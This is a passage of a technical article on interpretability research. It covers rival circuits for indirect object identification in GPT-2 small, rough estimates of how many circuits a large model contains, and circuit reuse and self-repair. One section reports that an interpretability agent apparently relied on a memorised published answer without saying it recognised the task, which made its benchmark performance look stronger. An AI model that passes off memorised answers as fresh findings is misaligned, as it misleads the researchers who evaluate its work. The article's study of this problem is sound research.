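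A subgraph of three edges is enough for 86.7 per cent. The edges run from the input to the first MLP layer, from there to head 10.7, and from head 10.7 to the output. This is surprising because head 10.7 is the negative name mover, which normally lowers the score of the right answer, "Mary". Cut off from the inputs that normally direct its attention, the head probably attends evenly to the whole sentence and lowers the score of every word in it. "John" occurs twice, so it loses more than "Mary". If that is right, the subgraph solves the task by a method that the intact model doesn't use, much as the published circuit did on DoubleIO.

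Chen and colleagues argue that even these three edges aren't essential, but removing all three from the subgraphs they had already found lowered the average accuracy to 52.3 per cent. When they barred the search from using any of the three, it found no subgraph that scored above 80 per cent. The search succeeded without them only after they split the sentences by the order of the names. That makes the task easier, because a subgraph can then succeed by always choosing the name in the same position. Wang and colleagues had mixed the two orders to prevent this shortcut. Removing any one of the three edges from the full model left accuracy above 99 per cent, but removing any two lowered it to about 31 per cent. This is puzzling because the edges form a single chain, which removing one edge should already break.

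The scoring rule also affects how much rival circuits differ. Using a different search method, Chen and colleagues compared circuits that only had to get the name right with circuits that had to match the model's probabilities for every possible next word. The least similar pair shared 6 per cent of their edges under the first requirement and 34 per cent under the second. Much of the freedom to find rival circuits therefore comes from requiring only the right name.

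*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* starts from a similar observation and reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. The researchers ran ACDC on Pythia, a family of open models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and extracted 75 circuits for copying a token from an earlier sequence. They used tokens that were rare or common in the training data. In the largest model, even two circuits from the same frequency band shared only about 39 per cent of their edges. But edges found only in one band's circuits helped almost as much with the other bands. In every model except the smallest, a core of edges shared by most bands recovered at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small models to follow two distinct rules, and the tests distinguished the two rules.

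So a different set of edges isn't necessarily a different mechanism. The disagreement is about whether two subgraphs that share few edges do the same computation, which counting edges can't settle. The Pythia study covers copying and, more briefly, subject-verb agreement, and nobody has run its full set of tests on IOI. The freedom to choose among circuits may also vary from prompt to prompt. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in three families of language models, and found alternative circuits more often when the model had low confidence in its answer.

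Rai and colleagues found the opposite problem, a single circuit that contains two separate mechanisms. They mixed arithmetic problems with questions about which object is in which box, then ran an ordinary circuit search on the mixture in Llama-3.1-8B. The search returned one circuit with a faithfulness of 0.92 on arithmetic and 0.70 on the box questions, even though a circuit found for either task alone did badly on the other. High faithfulness on IOI therefore can't show that GPT-2 small handles all IOI sentences in the same way.

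### A benchmark that models have memorised

Researchers now also use IOI to test AI agents that do interpretability research. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built one on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.1. They gave it the heads of a known circuit and let it run patching experiments and inspect attention patterns to work out what each head does. A second model, GPT-5, compared its answers with the published ones. Across six circuits, the agent seemed competitive with human experts.

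Then the researchers asked Claude what it knew about the IOI circuit, without any experiments. It listed the heads by number and described their roles. The list was nearly right, but it wrongly included two heads in the duplicate token class. GPT-5 showed signs of knowing the answer too. This would have been easy to miss, because the agent never said it recognised the task and mostly avoided the paper's terminology.

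Memory doesn't account for all of the agent's success. When Haklay and colleagues mixed increasing amounts of noise into the experimental results, its accuracy dropped sharply once the noise made up more than 70 per cent, so it was using the evidence. Below that level accuracy hardly changed, either because the agent could still detect the pattern or because it relied on memory.

They also tried a check that doesn't rely on a published answer. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the model's output. They measured that change for pairs of heads in the IOI circuit and scored how well different groupings of heads fit the measurements, on a scale from −1 to 1. Random groupings averaged −0.28, and the classes that Wang and colleagues defined by hand scored 0.21.

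## Estimates of how many circuits a large model contains

Nobody appears to have published a census of the circuits in a large language model. The available figures are either guesses or counts of other things, such as components, features or skills. A census would also need a rule for what counts as one circuit. For example, the rule would have to settle whether two subgraphs that share few edges but perform indirect object identification (IOI) equally well are one circuit or two.

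Different rules for counting circuits give estimates that differ by a factor of many millions. Llama 3.1 8B is convenient for comparing these rules because Meta publishes its configuration and, with eight billion parameters, it is much larger than GPT-2 small but much smaller than the largest models.

### Amodei's estimate

The most direct estimate comes from *The Urgency of Interpretability*, an April 2025 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He writes of circuits that "we expect there are millions within a model that interact in complex ways". He also thinks there may be "a billion or more concepts in even a small model". He gives no reasoning for either number and doesn't say how large a small model is. At the time, Anthropic had found only a small number of circuits, by hand.

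Amodei uses "circuit" to mean a group of features that carries out a step. In his example, someone asks a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. A "located within" circuit leads from Dallas to Texas, and a second circuit leads from "Texas" and "capital" to Austin. The IOI circuit, which runs from input to output, might count as three or four circuits in this sense.

His two numbers also imply that most circuits are fairly general. If a model has a billion concepts and only a few million circuits, each circuit has to serve hundreds of concepts. The "located within" circuit, for example, would have to work for many cities and states, rather than each city having its own circuit.

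### Counting components and connections

Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 attention heads and 458,752 neurons (14,336 per layer). These counts are exact, but they are little help in estimating the number of circuits, because a circuit uses many components, each of which can also be part of many other circuits.

Counting connections comes closer to counting what a circuit is made of. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, count 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small, using whole heads and MLPs as nodes. The number is high because the residual stream connects each node to all the later ones. Including the model's input and final output as nodes, and giving each head separate inputs for its query, key and value, yields exactly this total.

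By the same rule, Llama 3.1 8B has about 1.6 million edges. Its heads share keys and values in groups of four, and counting each shared input only once halves the total to about 0.8 million.

The number of edges puts no useful limit on the number of circuits. A circuit can be any subset of the edges, and GPT-2 small's edges have about 10^9,780 subsets, though almost none of these would explain anything. The number of edges gives a useful limit only if circuits cannot share them. Hanna and colleagues looked for circuits that use 1 to 2 per cent of GPT-2 small's edges and recover at least 85 per cent of its performance on a task. Between 50 and 100 circuits of that size would fit into the model without sharing an edge, compared with five if they cannot share a head.

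### Circuits that share no weights

Another way to estimate the number is to divide a model's total weights by the weights in one circuit. Each head in GPT-2 small has about 197,000 weights, so the 26 heads of the IOI circuit have about 5.1 million. Llama 3.1 8B has about 8 billion weights, which suggests that it could hold about 1,600 circuits of this size without sharing weights between them.

The division counts all weights equally, although they aren't interchangeable. Only about a sixth of Llama's weights are in attention heads, and each of its heads is several times as large as a head in GPT-2 small. Llama's 1,024 heads can form at most 39 non-overlapping sets of 26.

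The figure of 5.1 million also leaves out the MLPs, which the IOI circuit needs. If the circuit includes the weights of all 12 MLP layers, it has about 62 million weights, and the estimate falls from 1,600 circuits to 130.

As with GPT-2 small, these limits are too low to account for everything the model can do, so its circuits must overlap. Theoretical work on superposition shows that even unrelated circuits can overlap.

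### Circuits in superposition

Giving each circuit its own neurons leaves most of a network's weights unused. Suppose a layer is 4,096 neurons wide, with a weight for every pairing of an input and an output, and each circuit needs 64 neurons. The layer then has room for 64 circuits. Each circuit needs only the 64 × 64, or 4,096, weights between its own neurons. Together, the 64 circuits use about 262,000 of the layer's 16.8 million weights, or 1.6 per cent, and the rest are zero.

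If each neuron takes part in several circuits, the circuits can use the idle weights as well. Based on its weights alone, the layer would have room for 4,096 circuits. The circuits then interfere with one another, as features in superposition do, but the network can tolerate this as long as only a few circuits are active at a time.

Bushnaq and Mendel (2024), in *Circuits in Superposition*, developed this idea into a mathematical framework for compressing many small networks into a large one. They concluded that how many fit depends on the small networks' total parameter count, not their neuron count.

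This removes the limit of 39, which came from giving each circuit its own heads, but not the limit of 1,600. If every circuit needed 5.1 million weights' worth of information that no other circuit used, superposition couldn't fit more than 1,600 circuits into eight billion weights. Llama can exceed that number only if its circuits reuse parts for the same job, so that the shared weights count once, or if a circuit needs much less information than its heads can hold. Both are likely. Counting whole heads may overstate what a circuit needs, because a task may depend on only some of what each head does.

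Bushnaq and Mendel added a note in August 2025 saying that some of the mathematics in their framework was wrong, though they thought the general conclusions survived. The follow-up, *Circuits in Superposition 2: Now with Less Wrong Math*, reports that errors in the original construction grew too large over several layers and presents a modified construction that fixes this.

A later post, *rotations in superposition*, describes a test of the framework. The experimenters set the weights of an MLP by hand so that it would perform many small rotations, each on its own pair of input features. The updated framework worked when

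T × (d/D)² < 0.004

where T is the number of small circuits, d is the width of each and D is the width of the large network. The left side is roughly the share of the network's weights that the circuits would fill if each had its own. For the layer of 4,096 neurons and circuits of 64, the condition allows only 16 circuits, fewer than the 64 that fit side by side. Superposition starts to pay only when the network is more than 250 times as wide as each circuit. Networks small enough to run on a laptop therefore left little room for it. A large model is wide enough, but only for narrow circuits.

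#### The smallest circuits

Other researchers have calculated how many logical ANDs a network can compute. An AND, the simplest circuit they could define, detects whether two features are both present. Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, prove an upper limit by counting. If a network's parameters take up B bits, they have at most 2^B possible settings. A network that can learn any list of m ANDs needs a different setting for each list. The number of possible lists grows so quickly with m that B must be at least on the order of m log m. This is about log m bits per AND, the information needed to pick it out from the alternatives.

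This limits a network of n neurons to computing on the order of n²/log n features. Before this result, no one had ruled out an exponential number. A network can store exponentially many features as nearly perpendicular directions, but Adler and Shavit show that it can't compute that many. They also construct a network that comes close to the limit and makes no errors if only a few input features are active at once. They conclude that the number of parameters in a network is a good estimator of the number of features it computes.

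Llama 3.1 8B's weights take up about 128 billion bits at 16 bits each. An AND would take about 32 bits, so the model could compute at most about four billion ANDs. This estimate leaves out constant factors, which the proof doesn't determine, and assumes that the model uses every bit of every weight. The real limit is probably lower. Adler and Shavit also prove a somewhat weaker limit for networks that are allowed to produce the right outputs in any order.

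In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) reach a smaller capacity with a different construction. A network of width d can imitate a logical circuit of width about d^1.5, and the circuit can have many layers because extra layers in the network correct errors. For Llama's residual stream, which has a width of 4,096, d^1.5 is about 262,000 and d² is about 16.8 million. The logarithmic factors that these formulas omit could change both numbers considerably.

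According to *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026), Adler and Shavit obtain the higher capacity by thresholding after each stage, which resets every signal to fully on or fully off, while Hänni and colleagues let signals remain approximate and correct them periodically.

It is uncertain whether trained models work like either construction. *Compressed Computation* (2025) notes that such constructions generally rely on sparse weights (nearly all zero or negligible), which training doesn't have to produce. But Adler and Shavit cite later experiments in which small networks learned one of their techniques through ordinary training. They also credit Hänni and colleagues with showing that networks with random weights are likely to imitate their construction, which may give training a starting point.

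### Features in Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4

If a circuit is whatever computes one feature, a model has as many circuits as features. The only large counts of features come from dictionary learning, and the largest dictionaries were trained on the activations of commercial models.

The published numbers for Claude 3 Sonnet, a model from 2024, differ. Adler and Shavit write that Anthropic's researchers identified about 12 million interpretable features, while Amodei gives more than 30 million. Anthropic's *Interpretability info sheet* gives only "many millions". The difference comes from what each figure includes. Anthropic's largest dictionary for the model had about 34 million entries, but roughly two-thirds never became active in a large sample of text, which leaves about 12 million.

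Researchers choose the size of a dictionary before they train it, so none of these figures measures how many features the model has. A larger dictionary may also split a broad feature into several narrow ones. Anthropic's researchers thought it "quite likely that we're orders of magnitude short" of a complete set. For example, Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the boroughs of London, but their dictionary had features for only about 60 per cent of them. The dictionary also covered activations from just one point, halfway through the model.

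In 2024, OpenAI trained a dictionary of 16 million features on GPT-4. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4's activations with the dictionary's reconstruction of them, the model performed about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power. So the dictionary missed a good deal of what GPT-4 uses, but this test can't show how many features it missed.

If a model the size of Llama 3.1 8B contained Amodei's billion concepts, it would have only about eight weights, or 128 bits, for each. By Adler and Shavit's argument, that is plenty for a feature that combines two others, which takes about 30 bits. It isn't enough for a feature that depends on ten others picked freely from the billion, because specifying those ten takes about 280 bits. A model of this size could have a billion features only if most of them were simple or followed patterns shared with other features.

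### Skills and the quantization model

Researchers can start counting a model's skills by looking at how models improve as they grow. They measure a language model's overall performance by its loss, which is low when the model gives high probability to the tokens that come next. Across many studies, the loss has fallen smoothly as a power law in the number of parameters.

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, explain this smooth curve as the sum of many small jumps. They suppose that predicting text requires a long list of separate skills, which they call quanta. A quantum is an indivisible module that might retrieve a fact or carry out an algorithm, so it is close to what many people mean by a circuit. A model either has a quantum or lacks it, and models learn the most frequently used ones first. The frequencies follow a power law, so that the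 chance of a prediction depending on the k-th commonest skill is

p(k) = k^−(α+1) / ζ(α+1)

Here α is a positive constant, and ζ(α+1) is the sum of k^−(α+1) over all k, which makes the probabilities add up to 1.

To get the loss, Michaud and colleagues assume that each prediction depends on a single skill, and that learning the skill lowers the loss on those predictions from b to a. A model with the n commonest skills has a loss of a on the predictions they cover and b on the others, so

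L(n) = a + (b − a) × [p(n+1) + p(n+2) + …]

For large n, an integral approximates the sum in brackets, and the integral of k^−(α+1) from n to infinity is n^−α/α. The reducible loss is b − a, the part that a model could remove by learning every skill. The share of it that remains after n skills is therefore

(L(n) − a) / (b − a) ≈ n^−α / (α × ζ(α+1))

The value of α comes from measurements on real models. If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, a model with twice the parameters learns twice as many skills, and the loss falls as a power of model size with the same exponent α. Michaud and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.083 for the Pythia models, leaving out the largest of the seven because it didn't fit the trend. They compare it with the 0.076 that Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020.

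With α = 0.08, ζ(1.08) is about 13.1 and the divisor is about 1.05. The first million skills then leave 10^−0.48 / 1.05, or 32 per cent, of the reducible loss. Other values of n give:

| Commonest skills learned | Reducible loss remaining |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 55% |
| 1 million | 32% |
| 1 billion | 18% |
| 1 trillion | 10% |

About 3,300 skills are enough to remove half of the reducible loss, but each further gain requires far more. The most common skill accounts for 7.6 per cent of that loss and the thousandth for about 0.004 per cent. If this model of skills is right, explaining one circuit covers a very small share of what a language model has learned, unless the circuit implements one of the most common skills. But the loss weights skills by how often they help with prediction, and a rarely used skill can still matter a great deal to someone who wants to know whether a language model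 is safe.

#### From the curve to a count

The exponent gives the shape of the list but not how many of its skills a particular model has learned. Estimating that also requires knowing how many parameters each skill takes up, or how many examples a model needs to learn one. Michaud and colleagues treat the number of examples as a threshold, τ. A training set of D tokens contains about D × p(k) examples of the k-th skill, so the last skill a model learns is the one for which D × p(k) equals τ.

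Meta trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 15 trillion tokens. If a skill takes 1,000 examples to learn, that is enough data for about 240 million skills, which would leave about 33 parameters for each. If it takes a million examples, the data is enough for about 400,000 skills. The theory doesn't specify the threshold, which could easily differ between skills.

The evidence for the theory is strongest in an artificial setting. Michaud and colleagues trained small networks on 500 versions of a puzzle. In each version, the network had to determine whether the sum of three particular bits in a string was odd or even. Some versions were much more common than others, following a power law. The networks learned each version abruptly, roughly in order of frequency, while the overall loss fell smoothly.

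The results from real language models are less clear. When the researchers compared Pythia models of different sizes on individual tokens, the loss on some tokens dropped suddenly at one size, but on most it fell gradually over several sizes. They suggest that predicting the tokens with gradual improvement depends on several skills at once, but acknowledge that it might be simpler to treat learning as a smooth process with no separate skills. They think their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is discrete.

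They also tried to find the skills directly. They took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted confidently and correctly, and grouped the tokens whose predictions would change in similar ways if the model's parameters changed. Many of the groups were coherent, such as one made up of numbers that continued a sequence. The researchers chose the number of groups themselves, 400 in their main example, so it isn't a count of the model's skills. But they could test how quickly the sizes fell when the groups were ranked from largest to smallest. The sizes followed a power law with an exponent of about −1.24, compared with the −1.08 that the theory predicts. They put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so the result is compatible with the theory but doesn't confirm it.

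Later work also describes a long list of skills but differs on how models learn them. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) derives a power law over subtasks from assumptions about the data instead of assuming it from the start. In that theory, networks learn many subtasks gradually and in parallel, so a half-trained model would have a great many partly learned skills and no definite number of them.

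According to *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), the quantization model accurately predicts the effect of model size but usually underestimates how quickly loss falls with more training steps. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) uses the theory to explain that a larger model benefits less when new text is limited because repeating the same text supplies no new rare skills. In its formula, model size and data jointly determine how many skills a model learns, whereas Michaud and colleagues treated each as a separate limit.

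Michaud and colleagues conclude that if their hypothesis is correct, understanding a network reduces to enumerating its quanta, or skills. They also say that the quanta might depend on one another in a hierarchy. In that case, an enumeration would leave out how the quanta fit together.

### A lookup table of shallow circuits

An informal hypothesis from 2026, which combines several of these ideas, is that a language model works like an enormous lookup table whose entries are short circuits in superposition. The circuits must be short because a model has only a fixed number of layers to compute each token. On this view, the model uses fairly simple cues in the text to select circuits. It solves longer problems by writing out intermediate steps, so that the output of one circuit becomes input for the next.

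The proposer guessed that a model with a trillion parameters has fewer than a quadrillion circuits, but warned that this was extremely speculative. The guess allows up to 1,000 circuits per parameter. At that ratio, Llama 3.1 8B could have up to eight trillion, about 2,000 times the most generous estimate of how many unrelated ANDs it can hold. The guess is safe as an upper bound, but a model can't have anywhere near that many independent circuits, because its weights couldn't specify them all. The count could come close only if the same circuit were counted again each time it appeared in a new combination.

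Critics of the hypothesis agreed that models contain many shallow circuits but disputed how separate they are. Some expected the circuits to be much shorter than a full pass through the model and to trigger one another in sequence, so that a small set of parts could produce a very large number of behaviours. Others thought that models also learn some deeper, more general procedures, and that the shallow circuits fill in where these are missing.

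### Comparing the estimates

| Route | What it counts | Figure for Llama 3.1 8B | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's expectation | groups of features | millions, for an unspecified model | no published reasoning |
| Components | heads and neurons | 1,024 and 458,752 | one part can do several jobs |
| Edges | connections between heads and MLPs | 0.8 to 1.6 million | a circuit uses many edges |
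| Separate heads | sets of 26 heads | 39 | real circuits share heads |
| Separate weights | sets of 5.1 million weights | about 1,600 | leaves out MLPs and reuse |
| Superposition | ANDs of two features | at most about 4 billion | ignores constant factors |
| Features | entries in a dictionary | none; about 12 million active in Claude 3 Sonnet | researchers choose the dictionary's size |
| Skills | quanta | 400,000 to 240 million | depends on an unknown threshold |
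| Lookup table | shallow circuits | fewer than 8 trillion | a guess, far above capacity |

The largest differences between estimates come from different definitions of a circuit. The figures of 39 and four billion differ mainly because the first counts sets of 26 whole heads and the second counts combinations of two features. No experiment could show which unit is right, whether the IOI circuit is one circuit or four, or whether a model that can name the state for each of 300 cities does so with 300 circuits or one.

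Other differences are about facts that researchers could discover. They could find out how many of a model's features a dictionary misses by checking whether it includes features for things the model demonstrably knows, as with the London boroughs. They could estimate the threshold for learning a skill by controlling how often it appears in the training data. Whether skills are discrete at all is also a factual question, and evidence that they aren't would undermine any count of them.

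How much circuits overlap is also a factual question, and it matters more than any of these counts for explaining a model.

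## Shared parts and interactions between circuits

Circuits affect one another, so researchers can't fully explain a model by working through a list of circuits and describing each one separately. Shared parts should make that list shorter, but the descriptions would still leave out the effects between circuits.

### From names to colours

In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) looked for the IOI circuit in the coloured-objects task, which doesn't involve names. Each prompt lists three items, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the colour of one. The prompt starts with a solved example to show that the answer should be a colour.

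GPT-2 small does badly at this, so the researchers used GPT-2 medium, which has 384 heads. They first found the IOI circuit there. It has the same classes of heads as in the smaller model, but its negative name mover, head 19.1, helps with the task instead of hindering it, because it attends to the second mention of the giver and lowers that name's score.

Path patching on the coloured-objects prompts revealed a sequence of steps similar to the one in IOI. Duplicate token and induction heads detect that the question repeats a word from the list, such as "pencil". Content gatherer heads carry information about the question to the final position, where mover heads attend to the colours and copy one of them. The repeated word identifies the object whose colour the model should give, whereas the repeated name in IOI is the one it should avoid.

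The researchers compared the most important 2 per cent of heads at each stage. The two circuits contained 32 heads between them and shared 25, or 78 per cent. The other seven were three S-inhibition heads and the negative mover, which only the IOI circuit used, and three content gatherers, which only the coloured-objects circuit used. Someone who already understood the IOI circuit would find three new heads among the 28 in the coloured-objects circuit. But Merullo and colleagues note that the circuit for choosing a later year shares essentially no heads with the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small.

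The researchers then used the IOI circuit to repair the other circuit. GPT-2 medium always answered with one of the three listed colours, but it chose the right one only 49.6 per cent of the time. The S-inhibition heads were active on these prompts, but they spread their attention over all the colours, which did not help the mover heads. When the researchers forced these heads and the negative mover to divide their attention between the two wrong colours, accuracy rose to 93.7 per cent, with no new mistakes.

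The jump in accuracy is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers needed the right answer to decide where the heads should attend. The negative mover lowers the score of whatever it attends to, so aiming it at the wrong colours was bound to help, and doing only that raised accuracy to 78.1 per cent. The mover heads, which the researchers hadn't altered, provide better evidence. When the researchers changed the S-inhibition heads, the mover heads attended less to the wrong colours and their contribution to the answer roughly tripled. S-inhibition heads have the same effect on name movers in IOI, so this part of the circuit does the same job in both tasks.

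### Removing another task's circuit

Two circuits may also share a part because everything the model does depends on it. A computer's power supply is essential to every program, but studying it won't explain how a spreadsheet works. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested for this in five models with two to four billion parameters. Their six tasks were IOI, addition, Boolean logic, a multiple-choice task about colours, and an easy and a hard set of science questions. The procedure was:

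1. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, estimate how much every attention head and MLP layer affects the answer, and keep the top 10 per cent.
2. Form the task's circuit from the components that appear in at least half of the 1,000 results.
3. Set the circuit's outputs to zero and measure the loss of accuracy on 200 new prompts. Compare it with the loss from removing a random set of the same size, with the same mix of heads and MLP layers.
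4. Repeat the removal with the circuits of the other five tasks.

Comparing each circuit with a random set of the same size tests whether the circuit matters more than an arbitrary piece of the model. Most of the circuits mattered more, though the one for Boolean logic barely differed from its random set. The last step tests whether each task has its own machinery. If it does, removing a task's circuit should harm performance on that task more than removing another task's circuit.

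Li and Subramani ran everything with two scoring methods, called EAP-IG and RelP, and repeated it with individual MLP neurons in place of heads and layers. Each cell below gives the EAP-IG result first:

| | Heads and MLP layers | MLP neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Share of one prompt's circuit that the task's circuit covers (median) | 88.6% / 78.4% | 3.9% / 4.5% |
| Extra accuracy lost by removing the task's own circuit instead of another's | 0.7 / 5.4 points | 29.4 / 26.8 points |

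When circuits were made up of heads or layers, removing another task's circuit hurt performance almost as much as removing the task's own. Neuron circuits were much more specific, except on IOI, where removing the task's neuron circuit left accuracy unchanged. But so few neurons recurred from prompt to prompt that these circuits hardly describe a task as a whole. Preliminary tests with sparse autoencoder features in one model gave much the same results as neurons.

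MLP layers account for much of the overlap. In Llama 3.2 3B, the six circuits shared 17 components, and 14 of them were whole MLP layers, half of the model's total. Removing that much of a model would damage performance on almost any task, so the result shows that circuits made of whole layers consist largely of general-purpose components, but it doesn't show that the model uses one mechanism for everything. Addition did use some components of its own. The researchers compared addition with each other task in turn and removed only the components that the other task's circuit didn't share. Addition lost 95 per cent of its accuracy, compared with 25 per cent for the other tasks.

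Merullo and colleagues counted only attention heads, so MLP layers can't explain the 78 per cent overlap between the IOI and coloured objects circuits. But Li and Subramani are right that overlap alone doesn't show whether two tasks share an algorithm or only use parts that every task needs. The repair experiment is better evidence of a shared algorithm because it tested what the shared heads do.

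### Three heads that count down

Researchers can avoid some of this ambiguity by working out what a part does and then searching for its uses. Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026) did this with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct in *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*. They asked the model for sentences of a set length, such as a 10-word sentence ending in "telescope".

Patching in activations from a prompt for a shorter sentence showed where the model stores the requested length. Patching the token "-word", which follows the number, made the model more likely to end the sentence early. This worked from about layer 4 to layer 18 and had almost no effect after that, so something in layer 18 had to be reading the length. Only three heads in that layer copied a noticeable amount from the token. One was most active early in the sentence, another in the middle and the third just before the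 end, so their combined output tracks how much of the sentence is left.

The heads also work when the text doesn't include a length. The researchers gave the model two random strings of equal length and the start of a third. When they replaced the activations at the closing marks of the first two strings with activations from shorter strings, the model predicted that the third would end at about the shorter length.

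They then built probes to find other uses. A probe here is a direction in activation space, which they computed by taking the layer's average attention output at a given distance from the end of a sentence and subtracting its average output everywhere else. They ran the probes on 10,000 samples from the Pile, a large public collection of text, and on 5,000 chat conversations. The layer's output matched the probes strongly near the end of

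- tweets quoted in news articles,
- DNA sequences that followed others of the same length,
- SHA-256 hashes, which are always 64 characters long,
- sequences of coin tosses and rounded numbers,
- and cells in plain-text tables.

It also matched them through most of a haiku, most strongly after the second line.

The survey shows that the heads produce similar output in all these places, but not that the model depends on it there, because the patching experiments covered only the sentences and the random strings. Dunefsky and colleagues also picked the examples by hand from summaries written by another language model, so nobody knows what share of the heads' activity is counting. Still, a researcher who treated hashes, tables and haikus as three separate tasks might have explained the same three heads three times.

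### The same algorithm in other models

The Llama model's countdown mechanism seems to recur in an unrelated model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. In the Llama model, the target length and the current position lie along two curves in activation space, aligned so that they match best when the position reaches the target. Anthropic's researchers had already found this arrangement in Haiku, where it helps determine when the model starts a new line.

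In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024), Tigges, Hanna and colleagues examined recurrence more systematically in the Pythia family. They measured how well models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters performed four simple tasks, including IOI, at many points during training on 300 billion tokens. They extracted circuits only from models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, because the two largest would have taken too much computing power.

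Models of different sizes developed name mover heads after similar amounts of training, between two and eight billion tokens. Individual heads didn't always keep the same function. In the 160-million-parameter model, head 4.6 became a name mover after four billion tokens and stopped being one at 30 billion, when other heads took over that function. The algorithm stayed much the same throughout training, and it was similar in the models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, with small differences. The smallest of these models didn't use duplicate token heads, and larger models tended to have larger circuits.

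Researchers can use an explanation of a small model to learn what kinds of attention heads to look for in a larger one, but they still have to find those heads in the larger model. Tigges and colleagues warn that harder tasks, which small models can't do, may be solvable by a wider variety of algorithms.

Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, argues that a model's type of attention affects how hard its circuits are to find more than its size does. In Pythia, every head computes its own keys and values. In Qwen2.5, groups of six or seven heads share them, an arrangement called grouped-query attention. Venkatesh counted how many heads he had to remove, starting with the most important, to destroy 80 per cent of performance:

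| Model | IOI | Induction | Factual recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 5 | more than 20 | 135 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 2 | 22 | 50 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 3 | 28 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1 | 6 | 1 |

(The factual recall figures are for facts that all three models in a family know. For the smallest Qwen model, the paper's text gives eight removals instead of one.)

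The comparison isn't fair. Removing one set of shared keys and values disables every head that uses it, which is half of a layer's attention heads in the two smaller Qwen models and a quarter in the largest. The two families also differ in training data and methods, as Venkatesh acknowledges. In the two larger Qwen models, the critical head for both IOI and factual recall is in the first layer. It may perform a general step that many tasks rely on, so removing it would break them without revealing how any of them works. Venkatesh's control, removing a random head from the middle of the model, doesn't rule this out.

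By contrast, Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, found specialised attention heads in GPT-2 and Pythia 6.9B but much less specialisation in Llama 3.1 8B, which uses grouped-query attention.

### Self-repair in larger models

Wang and colleagues found backup name movers in GPT-2 small and suspected that dropout had caused them. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) saw the same kind of compensation for removed parts in a seven-billion-parameter Google DeepMind model trained without dropout, so dropout isn't necessary for it.

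Researchers removed one attention layer at a time while a model completed 1,209 statements of fact. After a removal, a later attention layer often contributed more to the answer than it had in the intact model. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the score of the leading answer, also lowered it less. In the middle of the model, these two changes together restored about 70 per cent of the lost score.

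Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, showed that models also compensate for the loss of single heads, on ordinary text and in several model families. They compared how much a head adds directly to the correct token's logit with how much that logit falls when they remove the head. If a head adds 0.5 and the logit falls by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up 0.3. The repair was usually incomplete and varied widely from token to token, and sometimes the model did better without the head.

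Part of this repair involves no backup component. Before a model computes its logits, layer norm divides the residual stream by a factor, S, that is proportional to the length of the vector. Removing a head usually shortens the vector, so the factor falls to a smaller value, S′, and everything left in the stream counts for more. In the simplest case, a head in the last layer with nothing after it to respond, the change is

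change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in the head's direct effect

Suppose the original logit is 10, the head contributes 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. Removing the head then changes the logit by 0.20 − 0.51 = −0.31, so rescaling alone offsets 0.19 of the 0.5 lost. Rushing and Nanda estimate that layer norm may account for about 30 per cent of self-repair.

Components also counteract each other in intact models. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what successive layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, each layer partly reversed what the previous one had written. The average cosine similarity between neighbouring layers' contributions was about −0.2, where 0 means unrelated and −1 means exactly opposite. The effect was strongest in the first two-thirds of each model and didn't extend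 to layers further apart.

GPT-2 was one of the two families without this effect, so studying the IOI circuit did not reveal it. In the other families, a feature that a researcher finds in one layer's output may be partly gone in the next layer.

### Circuits that compete on one prompt

Some prompts activate two mechanisms that favor different answers. If a prompt places the Eiffel Tower in Rome and then includes a question about its location, the model can recall "Paris" from training or copy "Rome" from the text. Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) traced which mechanism prevails on such prompts in *Competition of Mechanisms* and found positions where changing the attention controls the outcome.

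Researchers disagree about what the heads that favour the true answer do. Ortu and colleagues proposed that they suppress copying of the false answer. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025) sets out the alternative that these heads suppress copying in general, as head 10.7 does in GPT-2 small. If so, they would also suppress copying of a true statement in the prompt, and it would be a mistake to call them factual recall heads. Experiments that use only false statements could not reveal this mistake.

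Competition can also make a circuit behave differently on its own than it does in the model. *Retrieval and competition* (2026) isolates a small circuit in a transformer trained on protein sequences. Proteins normally start with the amino acid methionine, and the circuit predicts it at the first position. On its own, the circuit also predicted methionine at 41 per cent of later positions, where the full model never did. Competing circuits in the full model suppress this prediction, so the small circuit explains why the model predicts methionine at the start but not why it stops.

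### Counting parts and counting pairs

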